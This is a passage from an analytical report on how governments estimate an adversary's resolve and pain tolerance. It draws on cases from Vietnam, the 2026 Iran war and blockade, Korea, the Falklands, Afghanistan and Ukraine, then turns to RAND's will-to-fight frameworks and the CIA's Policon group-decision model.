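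She also found that between 1945 and 2007 the United States carried out every threat it made in a crisis to force another state to change its behaviour, yet most of the threats it made after the Cold War failed. She explains this by separating three kinds of resolve: willingness to start military action, willingness to bear its costs, and willingness to inflict violence on the enemy. Weak states may believe that the United States will attack but doubt that it will bear heavy losses. Saddam Hussein drew this lesson partly from the American withdrawal from Lebanon after the deaths of marines there, which was evidence about America's pain tolerance rather than about whether it carries out its threats.

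Researchers also disagree about whether a reputation belongs to a country or its leader. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that the effect of yielding was about as strong after the leader who yielded had left office. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth found that a leader's own reputation matters more when the leader is more influential. A tool should therefore keep a country's record when a new leader takes over, but give it less weight if the old leader made most of the decisions alone.

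### Which cues deserve weight

Almost all of this research is about what observers believe, and their beliefs may be wrong. In 1982, for example, Argentina's foreign minister thought Britain's record on its colonies showed it would not fight for the Falkland Islands. Research has found that countries that yield face more challenges. This is good evidence that challengers expect them to yield again, but it does not show how often they do.

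A decision aid should be cautious in using past conduct to estimate an adversary's resolve. Recent behaviour towards the same opponent over the same kind of issue is the most relevant. The tool should record what the adversary was facing at the time, and estimate the adversary's willingness to start a fight separately from its willingness to bear losses. If a country has launched air strikes five times without losing anyone, it has shown that it is willing to launch them, but its pain tolerance is still unknown.

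Most people give military strength too much weight as a sign of resolve. A tool should count strength when it estimates an adversary's chance of winning and endurance to keep fighting. If it also raises its estimate of resolve because the adversary has a large army, it counts the same fact twice, and in the wars Mack studied, the stronger side often tired first. A leader's personal impression is worth recording with its date and reasons, but there is too little evidence about how accurate such impressions are to let one override everything else.

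The same research is more useful for estimating how resolved the adversary thinks one's own government is. Whether the adversary stands firm depends on this belief as well as on its critical risk. Its leaders probably base the belief on the military balance, the stakes, recent signals and perhaps a conversation at a summit. A tool can list what they have seen of each and use it to estimate their belief, which may be very different from one's own government's actual resolve.

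## Where have governments misjudged how much punishment an enemy would take?

A government that is unsure how much pain an opponent will tolerate can try hurting the opponent and waiting for it to give in. The United States did this to North Vietnam in the 1960s and to Iran in 2026. In both cases, officials made estimates beforehand that we can now compare with what happened.

### The theory behind Rolling Thunder

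From March 1965 through October 1968, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. President Johnson's administration wanted Hanoi to stop supporting the Communist insurgency in South Vietnam. It increased the bombing slowly and spared the most valuable targets at first, so that Hanoi would still have something to lose.

Gradual bombing fitted the theory of limited war that the political scientist Robert Osgood set out in the 1950s. *Vietnam and Limited War Theory* says Osgood saw limited war as a tool for bargaining with the enemy, whereas earlier writers had treated it as a form of combat. Gradual bombing also suited a government with conflicting aims. Since the Korean War, Washington had wanted to prevent a Communist takeover in Indochina without fighting a major war in Asia, but by 1965 it could no longer easily do both, according to The Wilson Quarterly's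 *Misadventure Revisited* (1983).

In February 1964, Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that bombing should work because North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, "has an industrial complex to protect" and was no longer a guerrilla with nothing to lose. If Hanoi valued its factories more than winning the South, threatening them should be enough.

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was less confident. When he recommended sustained bombing in February 1965, he put the odds of success "somewhere between 25% and 75%". He added that the policy would be worth it even if it failed, partly because it would answer the charge that America had not done all it could.

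### Early warnings about bombing

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already explored the idea in two war games in 1964, SIGMA I in April and SIGMA II in September. American officials played the governments in Washington and Hanoi. The Washington team bombed the North, but the Hanoi team kept sending men south, and Washington was drawn towards a large ground war without winning the concession it wanted. Bundy took part in the second game. The games showed only how Americans imagined Hanoi would behave, but they should have made the planners less confident.

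In November 1964, officials from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department, acting on behalf of a National Security Council working group, assessed Rostow's argument. They agreed that Hanoi was nervous about its factories and railways. But most North Vietnamese lived in largely self-sufficient villages, so bombing would do little to change their daily lives. The officials thought Hanoi's leaders would probably accept some damage in "a test of wills" with the United States.

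The intelligence agencies were not always right, however. In February 1965, they jointly judged that if the United States kept bombing and destroyed important assets, Hanoi was somewhat more likely to seek a respite than to intensify the war, but Hanoi intensified it.

### What the scientists found in 1966

In the summer of 1966, JASON, a group of leading scientists who advised the government, studied the bombing of North Vietnam for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. They reported in August that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. North Vietnam had little industry to lose, its forces in the South needed few outside supplies, and most of its military equipment came from the Soviet Union and China.

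The scientists also found no tangible sign that the bombing had weakened Hanoi's will. They thought the planners had overlooked extensive evidence that attacking a society tends to strengthen support for its government. They declined to estimate a breaking point and wrote that there was no firm basis for deciding whether any feasible amount of bombing would achieve America's aims.

The CIA reached a similar conclusion the same month in a long study called *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist*. In October, McNamara told Johnson he saw no sign that the enemy's morale was about to break, but Rolling Thunder continued for two more years.

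### The crossover point

On the ground, General William Westmoreland, the American commander, was looking for a different limit, a "crossover point" where Communist forces would lose men faster than they could replace them. They could have reached this limit on their endurance while still being willing to fight. In April 1967, Westmoreland told Johnson that Communist forces had passed it the month before, except in the two northernmost provinces. Johnson asked whether the enemy couldn't add divisions too.

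The crossover calculation required reliable counts of the enemy's dead, its recruits and the men arriving from the North. In a guerrilla war, the army could seldom measure progress by capturing important cities, so some reliance on statistics was probably inevitable, according to *The War in Numbers* (2025). The figures for American troops and casualties were fairly accurate, but most of the others were unreliable. A small error could change the result. If the Communists lost 8,000 men a month and replaced 7,500, they were past the crossover point. But if the army had overcounted the dead by 10 percent, the real loss was about 7,300 and the Communist forces were still growing.

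Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, identified a bigger problem in May 1967. The Communists started more than 90 percent of company-sized firefights, so they could reduce their losses by fighting less. Enthoven thought they could probably hold their losses to about 2,000 a week, or 104,000 a year, regardless of how many troops the United States sent. American officials estimated that around 200,000 young men reached military age in the North every year. Many were unfit to serve, but the Communists also recruited in the South.

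Hanoi therefore had a good deal of control over the losses the army was measuring. An analyst who saw losses fall might think the enemy was exhausted, when it had only decided to wait.

### How unusual Hanoi's losses were

Mueller's 1980 article *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* found that the Communists accepted military losses that were virtually unprecedented in modern times as a share of population. By his calculations, their rate of battle deaths was about twice Japan's in the Second World War. American strategists had based their belief in a breaking point partly on history, but the few countries that had lost as large a share, such as Germany and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, were mostly fighting for their own survival.

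The exact percentages are uncertain. If 600,000 Communist soldiers died out of a population of 20 million, the share was 3 percent. In 1995, Vietnam's government put the deaths at 1.1 million, which would raise the share to 5.5 percent. Many of the dead were southerners, so it is also debatable which population to compare them with. But the United States lost about 58,000 of its 200 million people, or 0.03 percent, and no reasonable correction would bring the two death rates close together.

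Mueller considers the central question of the Vietnam War to be why the Communists would bear such punishment for a goal that was far from essential to their state's survival. Hanoi could have abandoned the South and kept the North. Mack's idea that wars like this one are "total" for the weaker side therefore explains the behaviour of southern guerrillas better than that of the government in Hanoi. Hanoi's leaders seem to have valued unification much more than an outsider would have guessed from the territory at risk.

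A decision aid that had learned only from earlier wars would probably have made the same mistake as Johnson's advisers. If 95 percent of past governments had conceded before losing 2 percent of their population, the tool could reasonably have given Hanoi a 5 percent chance of holding out longer in 1965. It would have been foolish to keep that estimate unchanged in 1967, after two years of evidence about Hanoi itself.

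Many American commanders believed instead that gradual bombing had given Hanoi time to adapt and that a sudden, heavy attack would have worked. Their best evidence is that the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong heavily in December 1972 and the two sides signed a peace agreement the next month. But the United States had already agreed to let North Vietnamese troops remain in the South, so it was asking for far less than before. Hanoi was also fighting a conventional war by 1972 and depended much more on supplies, so the bombing may have worked through what Pape calls denial rather than through punishment. Hanoi captured the South in 1975, and nobody knows how much more punishment would have stopped it.

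### Would a war bring down Iran's government?

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran with strikes that killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Price and Jalonick (2026) report in *U.S. intel assessment* that earlier that month the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, had thought a change of government was unlikely after either limited air strikes or a longer, larger campaign, even if the leadership was killed. The council saw no opposition coalition strong or united enough to take over, and it expected the establishment to try to preserve continuity.

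The White House was more optimistic and believed that killing Iran's leaders would probably bring a quick victory, according to *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with little bloodshed had raised President Trump's expectations.

On 8 March, Iran's leading clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who is thought to be even more hardline, to succeed him. The Islamic Republic was still in power in December. So far the council has been right, but one case is only modest evidence of good judgement. Suppose the council had given the government a 90 percent chance of surviving and the White House had given it 40 percent. Someone who had found the two views equally plausible should now give the council's a probability of about 69 percent.

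The council's forecast also concerned survival rather than resolve, and a government can stay in power by giving in. The killings may have made it harder to predict whether Iran would give in or stand firm. Pascal (2026), in *Decapitation Strikes and the Problem of Strategic Prediction*, argues that analysts had spent years studying how the dead leaders made decisions and knew much less about their replacements. The council's forecast held up better because it depended on Iran's institutions, which outlasted the people running them.

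### How long could Iran withstand a blockade?

After a ceasefire in early April and failed peace talks in Pakistan, the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports on 13 April. Trump called Iran's leaders "pretty desperate". In early May, the CIA told policymakers that the blockade would take 90 to 120 days, and "maybe longer", to cause more severe economic hardship in Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months*.

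People familiar with the analysis said Iran was coping by storing oil on tankers that would otherwise have been empty and by reducing the flow from its fields to keep the wells working. One of them said that Iran's economic situation was "nowhere near as dire as some have claimed". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had predicted that Iran's main oil terminal would soon fill up, permanently damaging its oil infrastructure.

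A US official thought Iran could endure far more hardship than the CIA estimated, because its leaders had become more radical and more confident that they could outlast American political will and suppress resistance at home. An official also said that Iran might be able to move some oil by rail through Central Asia. In an April memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Alex Vatanka wrote that years of sanctions had conditioned Iran to endure hardship. He warned the United States not to overestimate the effect of economic pressure, although Tehran put the war damage at about 57 percent of GDP.

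The CIA's estimate was never cleanly tested, because the United States lifted the blockade on 18 June, after 66 days, under a temporary understanding with Iran. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the blockade returned on 14 July. If the count restarts from that date, the 90 to 120 days will end between 12 October and 11 November.

The signs of hardship roughly fit this timing, though some came early. In August, less than six weeks into the second blockade, Iran's leaders already worried that further economic punishment could reignite unrest, according to *Battered by war, Iran's rulers wary of more economic pain and unrest* (Hafezi, 2026). *'We have no money.'* (Ma, 2026) reports that by late November the government had stopped paying some state workers and pensioners, cut subsidies for food and fuel, and reduced supplies of cheap bread in seven of the country's 31 provinces. Inflation was close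 to 90 percent. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on television that economic war was far more difficult than one fought with missiles.

The CIA's estimate therefore looks reasonable, but it would have been hard to prove wrong. "Maybe longer" sets no upper limit, and "more severe" hardship could begin at many points. Fighting and new sanctions also hurt the economy, while Iran could still sell oil that had left its ports before July. The CIA could have made its forecast clearer by naming a measurable event, such as the first month the government failed to pay its soldiers, and by stating whether it assumed an unbroken blockade.

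### Hardship without surrender

The CIA's figure of three or four months was an estimate of how long Iran could endure before conditions got worse, not a prediction that it would then concede.

Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, made this distinction in May. He told the Washington Post that several months of blockade would not make Iran give in to American demands, because its leaders "don't think they need to capitulate". The official who thought the CIA's estimate was too low was also partly making a claim about will, since having radical leaders doesn't increase a country's oil revenue.

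By 6 December, the United States had blockaded Iran for about 211 days in total. Iran had not accepted the US demands from May, which included ending uranium enrichment, surrendering its uranium stockpiles and reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route that Iran had effectively closed. Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, describes American assessments from around the start of September that Iran was increasingly convinced it could keep the conflict going for months. US officials also saw little sign that Iran was preparing major concessions, and that judgement has held up so far.

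Economic pressure may still have affected what Iran was prepared to offer. PBS News' *Iran has suggested a deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that in September Iran proposed to reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks within seven days if the United States lifted the blockade, waived sanctions on Iranian oil sales and observed a ceasefire that included Lebanon. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) reports that Iran's leaders recognised the economic cost of a long confrontation, but that neither side wanted to give up its leverage first. Reopening the strait would mostly have restored the prewar situation, so counting the offer as surrender would be misleading. A tool that recorded only "conceded" or "did not concede" would miss this kind of conditional offer.

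Pain can also lead a government to escalate. The officials who reviewed the intelligence in September thought that more sanctions might lead Iran to escalate in the short term, and Iran stepped up its attacks on commercial shipping in November. Gornall (2026), in *Will ever-tightening economic squeeze force Iran to make concessions?*, reports that at the start of December analysts still considered further regional disruption a serious possibility.

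American leaders continued to expect success. The National's *Iran dismisses US talks as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens* (2026) reports that in September Trump said Tehran wanted an agreement "quickly and badly", while Iran was dismissing talks. On 5 December, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, predicted that by the end of the month Iran would have no oil income for the first time in 47 years. The Straits Times' *Iran to lose all oil revenue by end of year* (2026) reports that he also said Iran's leaders would "run out of rope eventually" and that it was a matter of time. His prediction about oil income can be checked at the end of December, but he gave no date for when Iran's leaders would run out of rope, so months without a concession would not disprove it.

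A decision aid could require forecasts to include a date or a monthly probability. Suppose an optimist gave Iran a 30 percent chance of conceding in each month of blockade, and a doubter gave it 5 percent. The chance of seven months without a concession is about 8 percent if the optimist is right and 70 percent if the doubter is right. An official who was 80 percent confident in the optimist at the start should now be only 32 percent confident.

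Ratcliffe could fairly object that the chance was never constant, because Iran was still selling oil that had escaped the blockade and the full pressure would only begin in January. Seven quiet months are therefore weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. But he should then have predicted in April that little would happen before the new year.

The result also depends on how much pain Americans will tolerate. Ma (2026), in *Iran admits the U.S. blockade is 'more hostile, more vicious'*, writes that Iran was betting it could endure economic pain longer than Americans would tolerate high petrol prices. Trump's party had lost Congress in November and some Republicans were willing to restrict funding for the war, but petrol prices had recently eased. If Iran gives in next month, it will have held out for about eight months, but if the United States lifts the blockade first, no one will know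 how much longer Iran could have lasted.

### Did the analysts fail, or did leaders ignore them?

When a government misjudges an enemy, its analysts may have been wrong or its leaders may have ignored them. Better analysis would help only in the first case.

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* blames the leaders for the decision to attack Iran. In early February, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued in Washington that an attack could quickly shatter Iran's military and might even bring political collapse. Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed it in ruder terms. Trump attacked anyway. The article calls this "permission capture", meaning that sound intelligence loses its influence because a president prefers advisers who make action seem easy. It rejects the more forgiving explanation that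 Trump had to choose between experts who disagreed, because most of his senior security officials dismissed the plan for regime change outright.

RUSI's analysts infer what the administration expected from what it did, instead of from what advisers told it. If it had expected strong retaliation, they argue, it would have sent more missile defences to the Gulf beforehand. If it had expected trouble in the strait, it might have attacked Iran's small boats before its larger warships. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on anonymous accounts of meetings, but poor preparation could also have resulted from haste or a shortage of equipment.

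Critics of the intelligence agencies also make reasonable arguments. Michael Rubin, a former Pentagon official, argues in the Middle East Forum's *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* that the council's joint assessments encourage groupthink because they claim a consensus among 18 agencies, some of which know little about Iran. He also says the agencies failed to foresee that Iran and its allies would fire at countries as far apart as Cyprus, Azerbaijan and Oman. He believes that someone leaked the council's assessment for political reasons and that the leak encouraged Iran to stand firm.

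American experts misjudged Iran's retaliation in several ways, as Ewers and Tabatabai acknowledge in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*. The experts expected Iran's allied militias to do more of the fighting. They thought Iran would spare Gulf states it considered uninvolved, but it attacked all six Gulf states on the first day. They also expected Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz only as a last resort, because doing so would stop its own oil exports. But Iran let its own cargoes through while keeping its adversaries' ships out, so the closure cost it much less than they had assumed.

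The evidence for groupthink is weaker, at least in this case, because the council was right about the government's survival. The leak could have made Iran's leaders more determined, since they would have learned that American analysts did not expect them to fall, but nobody outside Iran can tell whether it did.

Ewers and Tabatabai think the experts were right that Iran's government would be resilient and that hardliners might gain power. The agencies were therefore much better at judging whether the government would survive an attack than at predicting how it would respond. Leaders who went to war expecting a quick collapse can't blame the agencies for that expectation.

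Both kinds of failure occurred in Vietnam. The joint estimate of February 1965 and Westmoreland's crossover claim were analytic errors. Johnson's administration also kept bombing despite the results of the war games, the November 1964 assessment and the JASON study. But some officials doubted that the bombing would work. Bundy thought it worth doing even if it failed, and the Pentagon's concern for America's reputation had little to do with Hanoi's breaking point. A more accurate estimate of that breaking point might not have changed what they did.

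The two kinds of failure are easier to tell apart if someone has recorded the estimate before the decision. Just Security recommends giving Congress a record of what the agencies thought before any use of force, including their confidence, the gaps in their information, any dissent and the assumptions behind the administration's expectation of success. A decision aid could store this automatically. It should also record whether each number refers to a government's survival, the onset of hardship or the acceptance of a particular demand, because officials and reporters used the three interchangeably in 2026.

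## Where have governments misjudged whether the other side would fight at all?

In Vietnam and Iran, American leaders expected an enemy to give in sooner than it did. Governments have also been wrong about whether an opponent would fight at all. In 1950, the United States did not expect China to enter the Korean War, and in 1982, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands without a plan for fighting Britain. American officials overestimated the Afghan army in 2021 and underestimated Ukraine's six months later.

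### China in Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By early October, an American-led United Nations force had driven it back across the border, and President Truman asked his intelligence agencies whether China would join the war. The CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950), dated 12 October, judged that full-scale Chinese intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union decided on a global war.

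The analysts did consider that China might intervene to keep a Western-style democracy off its border and to protect its electricity supply from the Yalu River. But they thought that China feared a war with the United States, which could endanger the regime's survival, and that the best time to intervene had passed.

China had been giving warnings for weeks. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) describes how China's acting chief of staff told India's ambassador that China would never let American forces reach its territory, and how intercepted messages showed huge troop movements towards Korea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness". On 13 October, the day after the American estimate, China's leaders decided to go in even without Soviet military support.

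Chinese troops attacked in Korea on 25 October. Three days later, the CIA (1950) still considered the presence of organised Chinese units unconfirmed. The agency later recognised that China had accepted a grave risk of general war, but a national estimate on 24 November found no sign that a large offensive was coming. One began that day, and MacArthur soon reported 200,000 Chinese troops and a completely new war.

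Rose blames a belief in Washington that Moscow made the decisions for every communist state. Suppose an analyst sees a 5 percent chance that Moscow will choose global war and assumes China will intervene if, and only if, it does. The chance of Chinese intervention is then also 5 percent. If the analyst allows a 30 percent chance that China decides for itself, and a 50 percent chance that it would then intervene, the estimate rises to 18.5 percent. Washington's analysts were largely right about Moscow. Stalin did want to avoid a general war and had asked Mao not to launch a large offensive, but Mao went ahead.

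A small State Department group did take China's threats seriously, according to Ovodenko (2007). Thomas Patton, who had worked on the subject until 1952, objected in *A Personal Perspective* (2002) that Rose's article was unfair to the analysts, even those who had been wrong. In the analysts' defence, China's leaders were still deciding whether to fight when the estimate came out.

### Britain in the Falklands, 1982

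Argentina's ruling junta landed troops on the Falklands on 2 April 1982. The official inquiry, reproduced by the Instituto de Relaciones Internacionales (2007), found that the junta had wrongly assumed that Britain would respond with diplomacy, or at most a show of force, and that the United States would prevent a war. Senior officials told the inquiry that, at least early in the planning, they had thought a massive British response almost impossible.

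Argentina's preparations fit this account. Most of the landing force was supposed to leave within five days, and Argentina had no full plan for defending the islands until 12 April. *Argentine Secret Report Criticizes the Army's Conduct of Falklands War* (Montgomery, 1982) summarises a secret Argentine army report, which found that the army had sent senior officers who were good at administration and English rather than at commanding troops in battle.

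In June 1982, the junta's leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, explained his reasoning in an interview with the journalist Oriana Fallaci. He asked why a country in the heart of Europe should care so much about distant islands that served none of its national interests (Fallaci 1982, *Entrevista de la periodista italiana Oriana Fallaci al general Leopoldo Fortunato Galtieri*). The junta also took Britain's plan to withdraw its ice patrol ship, HMS *Endurance*, as a sign that Britain was leaving the region, according to War on the Rocks' *New Revelations from Argentina's Falklands Campaign*.

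Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2022), in *¿Fue la crisis de Malvinas una guerra de distracción?*, dispute that Argentina's junta misjudged whether Britain would fight for the Falklands. They found at least six Argentine intelligence reports from 1979 to 1981 that warned of a considerable British military response. On 23 March 1982, the military staff listed six possible British reactions, from nothing to a major task force. All three junta members later testified that they had not expected to beat Britain in a war. Schenoni and colleagues argue that the junta knew the risk and took it anyway, because it saw the islands as a loss it had to recover.

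The testimony is also consistent with miscalculation, because leaders who are sure they would lose a war may still invade if they are confident that there won't be one. The warnings may also not have reached the junta or its planners. Three officers planned the operation so secretly that they wrote the documents by hand. According to the inquiry, neither they nor the junta knew that the government already had an intelligence plan that treated war with Britain as a short-term possibility.

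The junta held on to the islands even after Britain signalled that it might fight. Britain announced its task force on 3 April, and the archive's notes on the Argentine Junta's *Military Committee minutes No.8"M"/82* (1982) indicate that the junta then decided to reinforce the islands instead of withdrawing troops as planned. The inquiry thought that cheering crowds had led Galtieri to make public commitments that left him little room to negotiate. The foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, later claimed that Galtieri had decided on 30 April to withdraw but changed his mind when British aircraft bombed the islands' airport the next day, according to MercoPress' *Falklands War a mistake bombing raid reversed withdrawal decision* (2007). Britain retook the islands in June. A better estimate of British resolve might have prevented the landing, but it would probably have been much less likely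 to end the occupation.

### The Afghan army, 2021

The United States had allocated nearly $90 billion to Afghanistan's security forces since 2002, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the American watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. On 8 July 2021, as American troops were leaving, President Biden compared 300,000 well-equipped Afghan troops with about 75,000 Taliban fighters and said a complete Taliban takeover was highly unlikely.

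The intelligence agencies were less optimistic. In June, newspapers reported an American estimate that the Afghan government could fall six to twelve months after the withdrawal. By about 10 August, officials were telling reporters that Kabul could fall within 90 days. It fell on 15 August. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said he had seen nothing to indicate a collapse in 11 days (quoted in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*).

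SIGAR's investigators called the collapse predictable only after it had happened, so what people wrote beforehand is better evidence. In April, American intelligence concluded that the Taliban was confident of military victory, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022). Air University's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* points to years of SIGAR reports on problems that made a collapse foreseeable, although nobody foresaw its speed.

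The Afghan forces had relied on Americans for air strikes, medical evacuation, supplies and intelligence because, SIGAR explained, the United States had designed them as a mirror image of its own military, according to Task & Purpose. Within months, 60 percent of their American-supplied Black Hawks could no longer fly. SIGAR found that the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors was the single most important cause of the collapse, VOA reports.

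Grounded helicopters reduced the Afghan army's endurance, but the US withdrawal also affected its resolve. The Washington Times (2022) reports that many Afghans thought the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban meant Washington was handing over their country. Afghan soldiers and police had been willing to fight earlier in the war, in which about 66,000 of them died. But estimates based on how they fought beside the Americans poorly predicted how they would fight alone.

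The speed of the collapse was hard to predict because each garrison's decision depended on what the others did. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of chain reaction in 1978. Suppose that, of 100 garrisons, one surrenders regardless of the others, another surrenders after seeing one surrender, a third after seeing two, and so on. All 100 fall. But if the second garrison waits to see two surrenders, only the first falls. Average morale is almost identical in the two cases, so even an excellent survey of Afghan soldiers might not have shown whether the army would last 11 days or a year.

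### Ukraine, 2022

In early February 2022, General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale Russian invasion. A RUSI study published that November found that Russia had planned to overrun Ukraine in ten days. Russia invaded on 24 February, but Ukraine held Kyiv, and by early April Russian troops had left the area around it.

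Russia's security service had evidence that Ukrainians would resist. Greg Miller and Catherine Belton reported in the Washington Post in August 2022 that polling for the service found that 84 percent of Ukrainians would regard Russian troops as occupiers and 2 percent as liberators. In another poll, 48 percent said they were ready to defend their country. Even that share was a serious problem for Russia, which was sending fewer than 200,000 troops to control about 40 million people, though someone hoping for a quick victory might have been reassured by the other half. The Kremlin seems to have expected a divided country whose government would run away, as Afghanistan's president had, but President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv.

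American analysts doubted Ukraine's will to fight and greatly overestimated Russia's army. Both mistakes led them to expect a quick Russian victory, so we can't tell from the failed three-day forecast how much each one contributed. Even a moderately determined Ukraine might have held Kyiv against an army that ran out of fuel on the way.

### What Congress asked afterwards

In March 2022, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. At another hearing in May, he defended the intelligence agencies' overall performance. Senator Angus King objected that the agencies had explicitly told senators that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks.

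After US intelligence agencies misjudged Afghanistan and then Ukraine, senators asked whether the agencies needed to change how they assessed a foreign military's will to fight, Daily Sabah reports. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said the National Intelligence Council would examine how analysts judged the will and capacity to fight. She said both were hard to analyse and that the agencies were looking at different methods. The government has not published a new method from that review, so outsiders cannot tell whether estimates have improved.

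### RAND's checklists

Analysts already had two frameworks for this problem, which the research organisation RAND had produced for the US Army in 2018. Ben Connable and colleagues wrote *Will to Fight* about military units. They define will to fight as the disposition and decision to fight, act or persevere when needed. Their model has 29 factors, divided into 61 smaller ones, at five levels:

- **Individual:** including ideology, desire for revenge, pay and competence
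- **Unit:** including cohesion, leadership and support
- **Organisation:** including training, doctrine and corruption
- **State:** including strategy and relations between civilians and the military
- **Society:** including identity and support for the war.

In *National Will to Fight*, Michael McNerney and colleagues define national will, which is close to resolve, as a government's determination to keep fighting even when success looks less likely or the sacrifices grow. Their model has 15 variables, including the stakes and national identity, and they argue that political and economic conditions often matter more than raw military strength.

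Afghanistan shows why both frameworks are useful. A government may want to continue after its units have stopped fighting, or its leaders may flee while some units are still willing to fight. The frameworks also make analysts less likely to count tanks without asking whether soldiers trust their officers.

RAND's researchers presented both models as exploratory and expected analysts to adapt them to each conflict. Neither model has fixed weights that turn its factors into a probability. An analyst could have given the Afghan army poor marks for leadership, corruption and support in 2020 and still not known whether it would last two weeks or two years. The national study used 15 variables and 15 historical cases. With that many variables, a standard statistical model could fit all 15 outcomes perfectly even if the variables were meaningless, so the cases can't show how much weight each variable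 deserves.

### How often are such estimates right?

These four cases are famous because someone was badly wrong. If an agency correctly predicts that a country will stay out of a war, few people write about it. These cases therefore can't show how often governments misjudge an opponent.

Elsewhere in the October 1950 estimate, the analysts correctly judged that China would not invade Formosa (now Taiwan) or Indochina that year. They also thought the Soviet Union would not intervene directly in Korea. It never did so openly, but Soviet pilots secretly fought there from November, so whether the analysts were right depends on whether secret intervention counts.

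If it doesn't, they were right three times out of four, but that could still be a poor result. If they had given each event a 10 percent chance, their Brier score would have been 0.21, worse than the 0.19 they would have got by giving each a 25 percent chance. Their real estimates contained no percentages, so no one can calculate their actual score.

American agencies predicted months ahead that Russia would attack Ukraine, while several European governments doubted it. According to a 2024 Vox article by Dylan Matthews, the State Department's small intelligence bureau judged Ukrainian resistance better than larger agencies did, partly because it used opinion polls. But the department's intelligence staff had agreed with the mistaken Korean estimate in 1950, so a decision aid should not trust one agency just because it was right last time.

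The best large sample covers intelligence forecasts in general. In a 2014 study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts, David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that the forecasts were well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. Nobody has published a comparable score for estimates of whether an opponent will fight.

### Four errors to check for

| Error | Example | Question for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
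| Counting weapons instead of motives | Biden compared 300,000 Afghan troops with 75,000 Taliban | Would these troops fight without their ally? |
| Assuming the opponent weighs costs as we do | Galtieri saw no British interest worth a war | What would its leaders lose by giving way? |
| Missing a change of leader or aim | Afghan soldiers expected less help once the United States decided to leave | What has changed since the estimate? |
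| Treating a divided side as one | Washington thought Moscow would decide for China | Who actually makes the decision to fight? |

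## What have computer models of an adversary done so far?

Governments used computer models of their adversaries long before language models existed. In the 1980s, the CIA had a model that represented a foreign government as a group of people who wanted different things. The KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, had a model that was supposed to warn of an American nuclear attack, but it measured American strength and not American intentions.

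### How Policon worked

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita designed the CIA's model, which the agency called Policon. The CIA later used a similar tool called FACTIONS. Bueno de Mesquita has not published Policon's code, but *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith, reconstructs an older version from his articles and books and reproduces some of his results.

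Experts on a country list the people or groups with a say in a decision. They score each one on the outcome it wants (its position on a numerical scale), how much it could affect the decision (influence), and how much it cares about the issue (importance).

Suppose the issue is how many ships the holder will keep at the disputed reef, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (all). An actor's weight is its influence multiplied by the importance it gives the issue.

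| Actor | Position | Influence | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 100 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Prime minister | 60 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Finance ministry | 10 | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |

The simplest forecast is the weighted average, (40 × 100 + 40 × 60 + 20 × 10)/100, or 66, which means the holder would keep about two thirds of its ships there. If the import ban then hurts the economy so badly that the finance ministry cares about nothing else, the ministry's importance score rises to 1 and its weight to 50. The forecast falls to about 53, even though no one's position on the reef has changed.

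Bueno de Mesquita's model goes further by simulating arguments between each pair of actors. When the navy challenges the finance ministry, the prime minister sides with the navy, because the prime minister's position of 60 is slightly closer to the navy's 100 than to the finance ministry's 10. The formula that Scholz and colleagues reconstructed gives the navy a 69 percent chance of winning before the economy suffers and 47 percent afterwards. In the model, actors who care little about an issue also often give way without a fight. Actors then change their positions, and the process repeats until the issue is settled.

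An actor's resolve is mostly an input that experts supply to this model. A newer version adds a score for how far each actor would rather lose than abandon its position, which is close to resolve, but someone still has to estimate it. The older version does calculate each actor's attitude to risk. It treats an actor as willing to take risks if the actor's position leaves it open to challenges from many others. But the actor may not have realised how exposed it was.

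### Was it accurate?

Bueno de Mesquita (2011) reports in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* that Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, tested the model more than 1,200 times at the agency and found it right 90 percent of the time. The Hoover Institution quotes Feder as saying that the CIA made these forecasts before the events happened.

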